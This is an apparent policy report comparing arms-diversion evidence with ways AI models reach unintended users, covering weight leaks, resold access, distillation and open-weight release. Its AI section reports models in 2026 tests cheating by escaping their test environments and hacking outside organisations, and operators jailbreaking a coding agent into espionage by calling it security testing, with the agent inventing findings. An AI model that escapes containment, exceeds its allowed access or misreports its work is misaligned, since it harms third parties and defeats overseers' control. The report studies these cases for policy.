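# Lessons from conventional arms diversion for preventing the spread of powerful AI models

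## What arms diversion is, and how an AI model changes hands

On 9 February 2016, Iraqi police in Ramadi recovered the tube of an anti-tank guided missile from Islamic State. Bulgaria had exported the missile to the United States Army 59 days earlier, according to *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) by Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons recovered in war zones. The Army had signed a certificate naming the United States as the end user, meaning the body that would hold and use the missile. Ten months later, a Syrian rebel group published a photograph of its fighters with another missile from the same lot. The serial numbers were close (286 and 365), which suggests that both missiles came through the same supply line. Conflict Armament Research asked the American government about the tube but had received no reply when it published the report.

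Specialists use the term "diversion" for what happened to the missile. Governments have tried to limit it with export licences, written promises from buyers, inspections, guarded stores, technical limits built into the weapon, tracing and buybacks. Companies that build powerful AI models now have a related problem, because they supply something useful and possibly dangerous to customers they choose, and someone else may end up using it. How much the older controls can help depends on whether AI models have the properties that made those controls work on weapons.

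### What counts as diversion

The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets common rules for international transfers of conventional weapons, requires its member states to prevent diversion but does not define it. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) therefore put together a description from existing national and international law. *Diversion Analysis Framework*, by Malaret Baldo, Martinez Miralles and colleagues, starts from this description, under which diversion is the rerouting or appropriation of arms, during or after a transfer, that breaks national or international law and could change who effectively controls or owns them. Diversion can happen at any point in an item's life.

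A potential change of control is enough, so a shipment that customs officers seize in the wrong port would still seem to count as diversion. The description covers gifts, leases and barter as well as sales, but only when the transfer is unauthorised. A government that passes rifles on to an ally diverts them if it promised to obtain the original supplier's consent and did not, but not if it has that consent. A diverted weapon therefore starts out as a lawful one. Conflict Armament Research put the main blame for illicit supply on governments and other bodies that acquire weapons lawfully and then pass them on, and found no unlawful conduct by any of the manufacturers it named.

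Definitions of diversion differ in how clearly they cover unauthorised use. Marsh (2019), in *Preventing Diversion*, defines it more briefly as movement from authorised to unauthorised possession or use. Project Ploughshares' *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle* also stresses that the treaty's preamble refers to unauthorised end use as well as unauthorised end users. Suppose that an army buys rifles for its border guards and then uses them against protesters, in breach of the terms of the sale. UNIDIR's main clause refers to a change of control, so it fits this case badly because the army still has all the rifles, although the list of examples beneath the clause includes redirection to an unauthorised use. Marsh's definition clearly covers the case.

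The wider reading of diversion suits AI better, because a customer can misuse a model without possessing it. In AI, diversion occurs when a model is passed to a user, or put to a use, that its lawful supplier did not authorise. The supplier is normally a company, which usually gives its authorisation through a contract, a licence or terms of service.

### The stages of a weapon's life

Malaret Baldo and colleagues built their framework from more than 200 documented cases. They sorted the cases by the stage at which the weapon was diverted, but did not estimate how common each route is. A weapon passes through manufacture, licensing, shipment, storage, use and disposal, and different controls apply at different stages.

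Insiders at the factory can steal finished weapons or make extra ones that are never recorded. Weapons are also first marked at the factory, with the serial number later used to trace them.

At the licence stage, the exporting government decides whether the sale may go ahead. Its leverage is greatest then because the goods have not yet left. The Arms Trade Treaty's *Possible Measures to Prevent and Address Diversion* (2018), a list of options for member states, puts most of the paperwork at this stage: checking the buyer's end-user certificate through diplomatic channels, looking into the brokers and shippers, and refusing the export if there is a significant risk of diversion.

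During shipment, a plane, ship or lorry can go somewhere other than its intended destination. Safeguards at this stage include escorts, satellite tracking, container seals, customs checks and signed delivery receipts.

Most weapons spend a long part of their lives in storage, where thieves can steal them, officers sell them, and careless storekeepers lose them. Storekeepers protect stock with inventories, locks, fences, and limits on who may enter, and the exporting state can add its own visits and counts.

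Once weapons are in soldiers' hands, an enemy can capture them, or the soldiers can abandon them, sell them or desert with them. The treaty paper has no separate heading for this stage. The depot's locks and fences no longer help, so the remaining safeguards are visits, tracing and any limits the maker built into the weapons.

Disposal does not always take a weapon out of use permanently. Guns left over from old wars go back into circulation, and someone with the right parts can make a deactivated firearm shoot again. Destroying old weapons is the obvious control, and the treaty paper suggests making sales of new small arms conditional on verified destruction of the old ones.

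Weapons often disappear at a different stage from the one where controls failed. Arms dealers posing as brokers for the Panamanian police used a forged certificate to obtain 3,000 rifles and 2.5 million rounds of ammunition from Nicaragua. The ship carrying them, the *Otterloo*, sailed to Colombia, where a paramilitary group received the cargo. The diversion took place at sea, but Nicaraguan officials could have prevented it by asking the Panamanian police whether they had ordered the rifles. By contrast, the trouble with the Bulgarian missile began after Bulgaria had both a signed certificate and proof of delivery.

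### What model weights are

The AI models behind today's chatbots are very large files of numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts what *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Scientific American) calls "billions or trillions of numerical dials" until the system predicts text well. The final settings of the dials are the model's weights, also called parameters. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, puts them through a long series of calculations with the weights, and converts the result into the next fragment of text. It repeats this process for each fragment of the answer.

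Most of the cost of a model goes into finding its weights. Anyone with the weights file, a program that implements the model's structure, and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. They can also alter it through fine-tuning, or further training on new data, which takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, warned that people can use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards.

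### Four ways to hand over a model

With hosted access, a developer keeps the model file and sells use of the model. The customer sends a request over a network, and the developer's computers run the model and return the answer. American laboratories generally offer their most capable models this way, so someone who uses GPT or Claude every day never has a copy of either. Because every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can monitor use and close an account.

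A developer can also put the file on the customer's own machines, which suits customers whose data must stay on site. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that its supercomputer Venado, which is on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. A developer may also give the weights to a few vetted researchers. In both cases the developer knows who has a copy, but the recipient does much of the day-to-day guarding.

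A third way for a model to change hands is inside a device. A phone, car or drone that runs a model without a network connection stores the weights in its own memory, so anyone who obtains the device also obtains a copy, though perhaps an encrypted one. The developer may not know where each device is.

Last, the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, making the model "open-weight". Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported one such release by the French company Mistral in October 2026. Publication is hard to undo because, as NTIA noted, people who have already downloaded the file can keep sharing it after a website deletes it. Mistral had released an earlier model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive complaints.

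A published model is almost impossible to divert, since everyone is an authorised recipient. But publication usually comes with a licence, which can leave some uses unauthorised. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. According to Willison's blog post *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), a business that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if its group's revenue exceeds 20 million dollars over twelve months. NTIA's general view was that such terms can be hard to enforce.

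A model can be distributed by several of these routes at once. Moonshot AI runs K3 as a hosted service and also offers it as a download. On the day of the release, Willison counted seven providers of hosted access to it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. When a customer uses a provider other than Moonshot, the company monitoring the requests is not the one that made the model.

### How big the file is

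The size of a weight file is, to a good approximation, a single multiplication:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers can choose the second factor, the number of bytes per weight. They commonly store each weight in 16 bits (two bytes), but they can round the numbers off to eight bits (one byte) or four (half a byte). This rounding, called quantisation, may make the model less accurate. When Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) cut the weights of an earlier Moonshot model from 16 bits to four, the file shrank by about 75 per cent, as the formula predicts.

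Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the technical description of the newer model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. They would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, but Moonshot trained K3 to work with four-bit weights, which would take up 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, about 11 per cent more. Part of the difference comes from the number format, which adds a shared eight-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 weights, bringing the estimate to 1.49 terabytes. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stored more precisely.

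A 1.56-terabyte file fits on one ordinary two-terabyte drive. It takes about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

### Weapons, chips and weight files compared

The table compares a weight file with a rifle, a guided missile and an AI chip, the specialised processor used to train and run large models.

| | Rifle | Guided missile | AI chip | Weight file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
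| **Cost of one more copy** | Materials and factory time | Much more than a rifle, from a specialised factory | High, from a very few advanced factories | Almost nothing: storage and a network connection |
| **Does theft leave a gap in the store?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the original stays where it was |
| **Does it wear out?** | Slowly, over decades | One shot uses it up, and its propellant and batteries age | Over years of heavy running | No, though newer models overtake it |
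| **What else does the user need?** | Ammunition | A launcher and some training | A server, electricity, cooling and a model to run | Chips with enough memory, software and electricity |

Rifles and other guns can last for decades, as long as someone keeps supplying ammunition. In Conflict Armament Research's sample of Islamic State weapons, more than 60 per cent dated from before 1990 and less than 2 per cent from 2010 or later. The ammunition was much newer, with over 15 per cent made between 2010 and 2017.

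Smugglers move chips as they do other physical goods. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. The US Justice Department has since broken up the network.

The hardware needed to run a model varies greatly with the size of its weight file. K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at any one step, but the parameters it uses change from step to step, so in practice the processors need quick access to the whole file. The hardware listed for K3 is a Dell data-centre server with Nvidia B300 chips. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run small quantised models on consumer hardware.

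## How transferred weapons reach unintended users

Malaret Baldo and colleagues listed the routes by which weapons leak but did not count how many weapons take each one. Conflict Armament Research's *Typology of Diversion* (2018) attempts such a count. Between 2011 and July 2018, the group's investigators documented more than 500,000 weapons, rounds of ammunition and related items in war zones, which made up 11,093 cases of diversion in 23 countries. They could identify the point at which the item left lawful hands in only 1,072 of those cases, just under 10 per cent.

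The group counts an item as diverted when a state loses control of it and an unauthorised user, such as an insurgent force, acquires it. This definition is narrower than those in the previous section. The data would exclude an army that turns its border guards' rifles on protesters and, it seems, a government that passes missiles to another government without the maker's consent.

### How investigators trace a weapon

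To trace a weapon that soldiers or police have recovered, investigators examine it, photograph it and record its marks: the serial number, the factory stamps and sometimes a stamp that an importing country added. The marks nearly always identify the maker. The investigators then ask the maker, or the government that licensed the export, who received the weapon, and usually allow 28 days for a reply. If the reply names a buyer, they can ask the buyer the same question.

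Conflict Armament Research's *Illicit Weapons in Afghanistan* describes an unusually successful trace. In June 2019 investigators recorded a Hungarian AMD-65 rifle, a relative of the Kalashnikov, that Afghan government forces had reportedly taken from the Taliban in Herat province. Hungary promptly replied that the rifle was one of 35,173 sent to the Afghan interior ministry in four shipments. The US Army had authorised the contract, and only the national police were supposed to use the rifles. A small company in Virginia had brokered the shipments, but it had filed for bankruptcy in 2013 and the investigators could not reach it.

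The trace identified the rifle's maker, buyer, intended user and last holder, but not how it got from the police to the Taliban. A policeman may have sold it or died carrying it, or someone may have taken it from storage.

Conflict Armament Research gives four common reasons why it cannot find the point of diversion. The item may be so old that the records no longer exist, the sender may have kept poor records, the marks may not be good enough to identify the item, or the governments and companies involved may not reply. An import stamp helps a great deal because it proves that a particular state once held the weapon, so investigators can skip the earlier transfers.

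The group warns that its sample does not represent the overall risk of diversion in any region, because its teams go where the fighting allows and national authorities cooperate. East Africa accounts for 575 of the 1,072 cases and the Middle East for 375, while West Africa, Central Africa and South East Asia together account for 122. None come from Latin America, where the *Otterloo* delivered its rifles.

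Selection bias in the tenth of weapons that could be traced probably distorts the figures further. A rifle with a clear import stamp, or one from a country whose officials respond to trace requests, is much more likely to be among the 1,072 than a rifle whose serial number someone has ground off. The authorities that let investigators inspect their stores also tend to hold weapons captured from their enemies, so diversion to a government's own allies may be harder to detect.

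### What the 1,072 cases were

The table gives the number of cases of each type and the quantities of arms involved. A case can be a single rifle or many thousands of cartridges. The quantities for unclear cases are the published totals minus the other rows.

| How the item left lawful hands | Cases | Share of cases | Weapons | Units of ammunition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield capture | 321 | 30% | 183 | 3,600 |
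| Loss from national custody, means unknown | 291 | 27% | 233 | 747 |
| State-sponsored diversion | 236 | 22% | 115 | 119,406 |
| Poorly secured stores | 124 | 12% | 125 | 0 |
| State collapse | 57 | 5% | 43 | 2,186 |
| Unclear | 43 | 4% | 36 | 80,259 |
| **Total** | **1,072** | **100%** | **735** | **206,198** |

In **battlefield capture**, an unauthorised user seizes weapons from state forces during fighting. The captured items came from factories in 28 countries. In 16 per cent of cases, they dated from 2010 or later, so the army lost them within a few years of receiving them. An honest end-user certificate does not prevent capture. An exporter can refuse to supply an army that is likely to lose its equipment, or can send it less. A limit built into the weapon would still work after capture.

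**Loss from national custody** covers cases in which a government was the last known holder and nobody has established what happened next. In 178 of the 291 cases, the items carry import or arsenal marks from four countries in the Middle East and West Africa. In the other 113, the exporter confirmed that the country where investigators found the item had signed an end-user certificate for it. Conflict Armament Research thinks it unlikely that these 113 involved an unauthorised retransfer. More plausibly, the items stayed with the same government until an enemy captured them or they leaked from a store. If so, capture and poor storage are both more common than the counts in their own rows. Better records would help mainly by showing which of the two happened, and when.

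**Poorly secured stores** account for 124 cases and 125 weapons, or about one weapon per case. The investigators interpret this as small-scale local theft and resale, and most of the cases come from East Africa. The zero for ammunition is misleading because armies usually record ammunition by production lot rather than numbering each round, which makes it hard to prove that a cartridge came from a particular depot. Ordinary depot safeguards can do more against this type of diversion than against any other.

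**State collapse** covers weapons that went missing when a government lost control of its stockpiles and its security forces dissolved. By then, no one is left to honor the end-user certificate or admit inspectors, so the useful measures come earlier, when the exporter decides how much to send and the maker decides what limits to build in. After a collapse, governments can still try to buy weapons back.

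### When a government is the source

State-sponsored diversion involves a government that knowingly backs the supply of unauthorised users. The 236 cases divide into three patterns.

In 44 cases the country that made the items supplied them directly to an unauthorised user. The same manufacturing country was responsible for all 44, and the deliveries went to two African countries. Export licences and certificates cannot prevent this kind of diversion, because the government that issues the licences is diverting the items. Other states can impose an embargo, or publish a trace in the hope that embarrassment has some effect.

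Conflict Armament Research investigated 150 cases in which a government imported arms and passed them on, and it knows of no end-user certificate for any of them. Two governments were responsible for all 150 cases, and the items turned up in four African countries. In nearly every case, the investigators had written to a manufacturer and received no reply. The two governments may have broken a promise not to pass the arms on, or the exporter may never have asked for one.

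In the remaining 42 cases, a government passed on imported arms in apparent breach of a certificate. Six exporting countries replied to the investigators, and their replies pointed to 11 states that seem to have retransferred arms despite signing certificates.

Documented broken promises therefore make up about 4 per cent of the whole sample, which is a minimum. The share would be 18 per cent if all 150 unanswered cases also involved a certificate. The exporter has more influence over retransfers than over most other types of diversion, because it can question the buyer before the sale, check the delivery and refuse the next order. But it has to learn of the breach first, and in most of these cases the maker had not replied to a letter about it.

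Battlefield capture is the most common type of diversion by number of cases, but it accounts for under 2 per cent of the ammunition in the sample. State-sponsored diversion accounts for 58 per cent, and for about 95 per cent of the ammunition in cases whose type is known. A few very large consignments could produce this result, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the pattern makes sense, because governments can move ammunition by the lorryload, while thieves and victorious rebel units can take only what they find.

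### How many leaks begin after a lawful delivery

In four of the types, the item was already in lawful hands when it went astray: capture, loss from national custody, poorly secured stores and state collapse. Together they make up 793 cases:

321 + 291 + 124 + 57 = 793, or 74 per cent of 1,072

The 42 apparent breaches of a certificate also began after the signatory had received the goods. Including them, 835 of the traced cases, or 78 per cent, began after the arms had reached a user who was entitled to hold them. If the 150 other retransfers also started with a lawful import, the total rises to 985, or 92 per cent. The rest are the 44 direct supplies and the 43 unclear cases.

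The true global share is probably lower. The typology has no category for cargo rerouted in transit, as the *Otterloo*'s was, and investigators working in war zones are badly placed to find weapons that criminals obtained with forged papers. Some captured weapons may also have come from the losing side's own factories and never been exported.

Some buyers buy weapons intending to pass them on, as with the arms that reached Islamic State through Syria. An exporter may discover this by asking how the buyer plans to use the weapons.

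### Islamic State's arsenal in Iraq and Syria

Between July 2014 and November 2017, investigators followed the front lines from the Syrian city of Kobane to the south of Baghdad and analysed more than 40,000 items recovered from Islamic State. They found two main sources of these items.

Some weapons reach unintended users through capture. Islamic State took large quantities of weapons from Iraqi units in 2014, and Conflict Armament Research found that many of its arms resembled those of the government it was fighting. In Syria, for example, it had more Russian-made weapons than Chinese ones, presumably because Russia supplied the Syrian government. About 97 per cent of its weapons and 87 per cent of its ammunition were in the calibres of the Warsaw Pact, the former Soviet-led alliance, so American-style equipment was less important than photographs of captured vehicles might suggest. Russia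 and China together made more than half of the arsenal. Former Warsaw Pact countries now in the European Union made over 30 per cent of the weapons and 20 per cent of the ammunition.

The other source was foreign aid to Islamic State's rivals. The United States and Saudi Arabia bought arms from EU members in Eastern Europe and, apparently, gave them to Syrian opposition groups, although the sellers had forbidden re-export without their consent. Some of the arms reached Islamic State, including the missile that arrived in Ramadi within two months of leaving the factory. All of the diverted material was in Warsaw Pact calibres, which are not standard in the American army, so an official in the exporting country could reasonably have wondered why the United States wanted it.

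Rockets were probably the most serious part of the leak. Nearly 40 per cent of the two common types of anti-armour rocket that Islamic State used in Iraq were made in 2014 or later, after the Syrian war had begun, and EU countries made almost a fifth of these. Some had tandem warheads, in which a first charge sets off the tank's protective outer blocks and a second hits the armour beneath.

Two details suggest that the supply was organised. Almost half of the weapons (845) had serial numbers close to those of identical weapons in the sample. They formed 240 sets, and the weapons in each set had probably left the factory together and travelled in the same batch or in successive ones. Someone had also tried to hide the origin of many items by painting over factory marks, grinding them off or moving ammunition out of its original boxes.

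Conflict Armament Research concluded that foreign supplies to the Syrian war had given Islamic State more and better weapons than it could have obtained through battlefield capture alone. It could not measure how much difference the anti-armour weapons made in battle. The exporters had the right control, a ban on retransfer, but their buyers included the United States, and a small exporter has few ways to punish so powerful a buyer.

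### The Afghan army's equipment

Afghanistan shows the effects of both a large, sudden loss and a slow leak that started years earlier. The United States spent 19.7 billion dollars on equipment and transport for the Afghan security forces between 2002 and 2025, according to the *Final Report* (2025) of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the American watchdog for spending there. The money bought 427,300 weapons, 96,000 ground vehicles, 17,400 helmet-mounted night-vision devices and at least 162 aircraft.

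These totals cover purchases over two decades, and much of the equipment had broken, crashed or disappeared before the Afghan government fell in August 2021. The US Defense Department valued what remained at about $7.1 billion. Two weeks before the collapse, the air force had 162 American-supplied aircraft in its inventory, 131 of them usable. SIGAR could not inspect any of the equipment afterwards, but it concluded that American-funded weapons and bases now form the core of the Taliban's security forces.

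The Taliban acquired weapons partly through battlefield capture and partly through state collapse. They took bases district by district from April 2021, and each one supplied weapons for the next attack. In June, officials in Herat emptied the city's depots to arm militias loyal to the government, so some weapons had left official stores before the Taliban arrived.

From February 2019 to July 2021, Conflict Armament Research documented about 1,600 weapons in seven Afghan provinces, most of them taken from the Taliban and other armed groups. Roughly half were copies made in workshops in Pakistan. American-made weapons made up only 3 per cent of the total, or 7 per cent excluding the copies.

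Those percentages understate the American share of the diverted weapons. The United States had also bought large numbers of Soviet-type weapons in Eastern Europe for the Afghan forces, such as the Hungarian rifle in Herat. These look like any other Kalashnikov to a casual observer, and they were more common in the sample than American-made rifles. The group believes that steady leakage from government stores made the Taliban less dependent on foreign suppliers.

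Poor records made diversion hard to detect. Until July 2008 the US Army did not require its contractors to supply serial numbers for the Soviet-type weapons, and in many cases staff at Kabul airport only counted the pallets. In 2014 SIGAR found missing or duplicated information for 203,888 of the 474,823 serial numbers (43 per cent) in one of the databases. A later Afghan system could sometimes identify a weapon recaptured from the Taliban, but it had rarely recorded the loss. Inspections after delivery were also inadequate. Conflict Armament Research argues that better records and regular checks from the beginning could have prevented significant losses. This is plausible for theft and illicit sale, but much less so for the summer of 2021, when the forces that were supposed to do the checking dissolved.

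Some of the equipment the Taliban seized was less useful to them than the rest. M4 and M16 rifles need careful maintenance, and spare parts and ammunition for them are scarce in the region, while local workshops can make parts for Kalashnikovs. The investigators expected the Taliban to keep fighting mainly with Kalashnikovs and to use the American rifles for elite units and propaganda. They also expected many of the American rifles to reach illicit markets, where buyers value them as status symbols.

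### Libya after 2011

Libya's government also lost its stockpiles when it fell, but no single successor took them over. Muammar Gaddafi's forces broke up during the 2011 uprising, and rival armed groups divided the country and its weapons between them.

*Typology of Diversion* uses a Libyan case to illustrate diversion through state collapse, though it does not specify how many of its 57 state-collapse cases are Libyan. A map of the case marks the Libyan port of Misrata along with Alexandria in Egypt, Bodrum in Turkey and Beirut in Lebanon, and distinguishes deliveries that were probably legal from the illicit transfer. State-collapse cases usually follow this pattern, in which a lawful export is followed, sometimes long afterward, by a leak that the exporter could do little about. Conflict Armament Research also identified weapons from Libya's national stockpiles among those that Islamic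 State used in unrelated wars in Syria and Iraq.

The 57 cases involve 43 weapons and 2,186 units of ammunition. A national army owns far more than that, so the figures don't show how much Libya lost. They do suggest that investigators can later trace little of such a loss. A rifle without an import stamp is very hard to trace once the office that kept the inventory has closed.

Libya has since become a route for arms as well as a source of them. The convoy in the next case entered Sudan from Libya.

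### Bulgarian mortar rounds in Sudan

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023. In November 2024, fighters allied with the army intercepted an RSF supply convoy in North Darfur and posted videos of its cargo, which included crates of 81 mm mortar rounds.

Reuters' *UN panel investigates Emirati links to seized weapons in Darfur* (2025) reports that UN investigators asked Bulgaria about a number visible in videos of rounds seized in Darfur. In a letter dated 19 December 2024, Bulgaria replied that it had shipped rounds with that number to the military of the United Arab Emirates in 2019. The Bulgarian foreign ministry told Reuters that nobody had asked its permission to re-export them. Human Rights Watch's *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (2026) describes the rounds as one of three known instances in which equipment appears to have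 gone from Emirati military stocks to Sudan's paramilitary Rapid Support Forces in breach of end-user agreements.

The UAE denies giving military support to either side. The trace shows that the rounds went from Bulgaria to the UAE and that they, or others from the same batch, were later in an RSF convoy. Who moved them in between can still only be inferred. In November 2024 the UN panel asked the UAE for the cargo manifests of 15 flights from its airports to Chad, which borders Darfur. The UAE declined, citing the short deadline, but described food, medicine and civilian vehicles on three flights. The panel's next annual report recorded the seizure without discussing where the munitions had come from, and Emirati officials cited this omission as a sign that there was no substantiated evidence against them.

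The convoy was also carrying Colombian fighters, and Human Rights Watch has since found that Colombian contractors on their way to Sudan had passed through at least two Emirati military sites. This circumstantial evidence makes an official Emirati role more likely, but it does not show who released the mortar rounds.

The agreement was useful to Bulgaria mainly after the diversion was discovered. Officials could then say at once that the transfer was unauthorised, but they had no way of knowing about it until a militia filmed the crates, some five years after the shipment. A visit to the Emirati depot might not have revealed much either. Armies fire mortar rounds in training, so a shortfall would have an innocent explanation, unlike a missing missile launcher.

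Other recent evidence from Sudan consists of individual findings, so it cannot be used to update the 2018 percentages. *The illicit transnational supply chains sustaining Sudan's conflict*, by GI-TOC, a research group that studies organised crime, describes an alleged diversion of air-defence systems that China had delivered to Chad. If the allegation is true, the case would count as a retransfer, with Chad as the lawful recipient.

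In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission said that foreign weapons, technology, fighters and supply networks were helping to sustain the war in Sudan (Reuters, *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes, UN probe says*, 2026). The UAE again rejected the allegations against it and said it complied fully with sanctions (Ata, *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan*, 2026).

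Badi (2025), in *Collateral circuits*, found that weapons seized from the stockpiles of the Sudanese army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) had already entered markets in Chad and Libya, along with new deliveries from abroad. A rifle that reaches one of these markets may have been sold several times since it left its lawful owner, and each sale makes it harder to determine which government lost it.

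## How AI models reach unintended users

Nobody appears to have compiled a count of AI diversions comparable to the 1,072 arms cases. The known cases come from journalists, government investigators, and developers who detected and disclosed them. They show which routes exist but not how often people use them. They probably over-represent hosted access, because a developer's servers record what its customers do, while nobody tracks what happens to a downloaded file.

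### Leaked and stolen weights

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Anyone could then download all four sizes of the model, the largest of which had 65 billion parameters and took up about 130 gigabytes. The leaker was presumably an approved recipient or someone close to one, but Meta never publicly named anyone. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but this did little to stop people sharing the files over BitTorrent.

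When the original LLaMA model leaked, Meta and the researchers it had approved kept their copies, but Meta could no longer control who else used the model. Five months later, in July 2023, it voluntarily gave up the same kind of control over the successor, Llama 2, by publishing it for anyone to download.

In arms terms, the LLaMA leak resembles a loss from national custody, since Meta could not tell which holder the files had come from, or how they got out. It differs in scale, because a stolen rifle arms one person, while the LLaMA leaker supplied everyone who followed the link. An exporter can tolerate an army that loses a few rifles in every thousand, but one careless recipient among a thousand is enough for a developer to lose control of its model.

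Theft by outsiders is harder to document. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* describes a reported break-in at OpenAI that involved product secrets and staff messaging systems, not model weights. OpenAI had not confirmed the details at the time. No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider stole the weights of one of its models. This is less reassuring than it would be for missiles, because a company may not notice that a spy or a dishonest employee has copied a file, and if it does notice, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

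### Models that got out of test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into outside computers without a human thief, which no rifle or missile can do. OpenAI (2026) was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype on hacking problems, with the usual safeguards off and no direct internet access. To cheat on the test, the models exploited an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its models were responsible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched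 more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered three organisations' systems (PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026)). The models sent commands out of the test environments over a network and brought back other people's passwords and data. OpenAI's statement does not mention any copy of the weights leaving, but it does not address the question directly. Anthropic said that its tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. No new user obtained a model, so these incidents are not diversion in the usual sense. They are closer to a shell landing outside a firing range. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, blame the people who switched off the safeguards and relied on inadequate isolation.

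### False accounts and resold access

A hosted model can reach the wrong user without leaving the developer's machines. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on a user's behalf, to spy on about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the operators got the model to cooperate by presenting the task as defensive security testing, then left it an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model also overstated and invented findings, so the operators had to check its work by hand.

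The spies never had a copy of the model, and Anthropic could watch what they did with it. A Bulgarian official had no comparable way to see how the Emirati army was using its mortar rounds.

When someone resells access to a hosted model, the developer sees an apparently ordinary account, but the person using it may be someone the developer would have refused. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop, a trade publication, the attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to hosted ones. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

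Limiting a model to a short list of chosen customers may not keep it from unintended users. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. On 13 June Semafor, a news site, reported an unconfirmed suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If the group did gain access, that matters more than ordinary account fraud, because Anthropic had picked the recipients itself.

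Each of these cases has an equivalent in arms diversion. Someone who opens an account under a false identity is like the dealers behind the *Otterloo* shipment, who posed as brokers for the Panamanian police. Reselling access is like retransferring weapons without the supplier's consent. The spies who lied to the model about their purpose are like the army that used its border guards' rifles against protesters.

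AI developers have more control after delivery than arms suppliers do. Nicaragua lost its 3,000 rifles for good when the ship sailed, whereas a developer can close an account in the middle of a campaign. The buyer keeps whatever the model has already produced, such as stolen files or working attack code, but gets nothing more.

An AI developer is less able than an arms exporter to prevent diversion before delivery. Someone using forged documents to buy a shipload of rifles has to place a large, conspicuous order, and an official can telephone the supposed buyer. AI accounts are cheap, and most customers are too small for anyone to check this way. An exporter can also punish a buyer by refusing the next order, but that threat means little to an AI customer who can return under another name the same day.

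### Distillation by rivals

Some people use false accounts to collect a model's answers and train another model on them. This technique, called distillation, lets a rival gain some of the model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in ordinary work. Google reported the same month that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling from Anthropic's models (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

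These counts don't measure how much the rivals gained. Only a rival can compare its model with and without the collected answers, and it has no reason to publish the comparison. The size of the loss is therefore unknown, even where the number of requests is known fairly exactly.

Distillation does not fit Conflict Armament Research's typology because the original model stays with its developer. The closest parallel in the Afghan evidence is the copied weapons from workshops in Pakistan, but the comparison is loose. A gunsmith can take a rifle apart and measure every piece, while a distiller sees only how the model behaves and must supply the chips, the engineers and a model of its own to train. Both end up with something that works independently of the original supplier, so closing a distiller's accounts will not take away the model it has already trained.

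A rival can also train its own model instead of obtaining someone else's, just as a state that makes its own missiles has no need to divert another's. Gomes cites DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025. Despite American restrictions on chip exports, its Chinese developer produced a model that it claimed could rival leading proprietary systems at a fraction of the cost.

The importance of stopping distillation depends on how much Chinese laboratories rely on it, which is disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's select committee on China, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If so, stopping distillation would widen the American lead considerably, but if Chinese laboratories could have done most of the work themselves, it would mainly delay them. The committees'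 report is a political document that argues a position on dependence on China, and the public figures on accounts and exchanges are not enough to settle the question.

### Publication and Kimi K3

Moonshot AI had commercial reasons for publishing the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Within days of announcing the model, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computers, and Scientific American noted that publication would spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own machines. Publishing the weights does not seem to have hurt sales, as Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since the release (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

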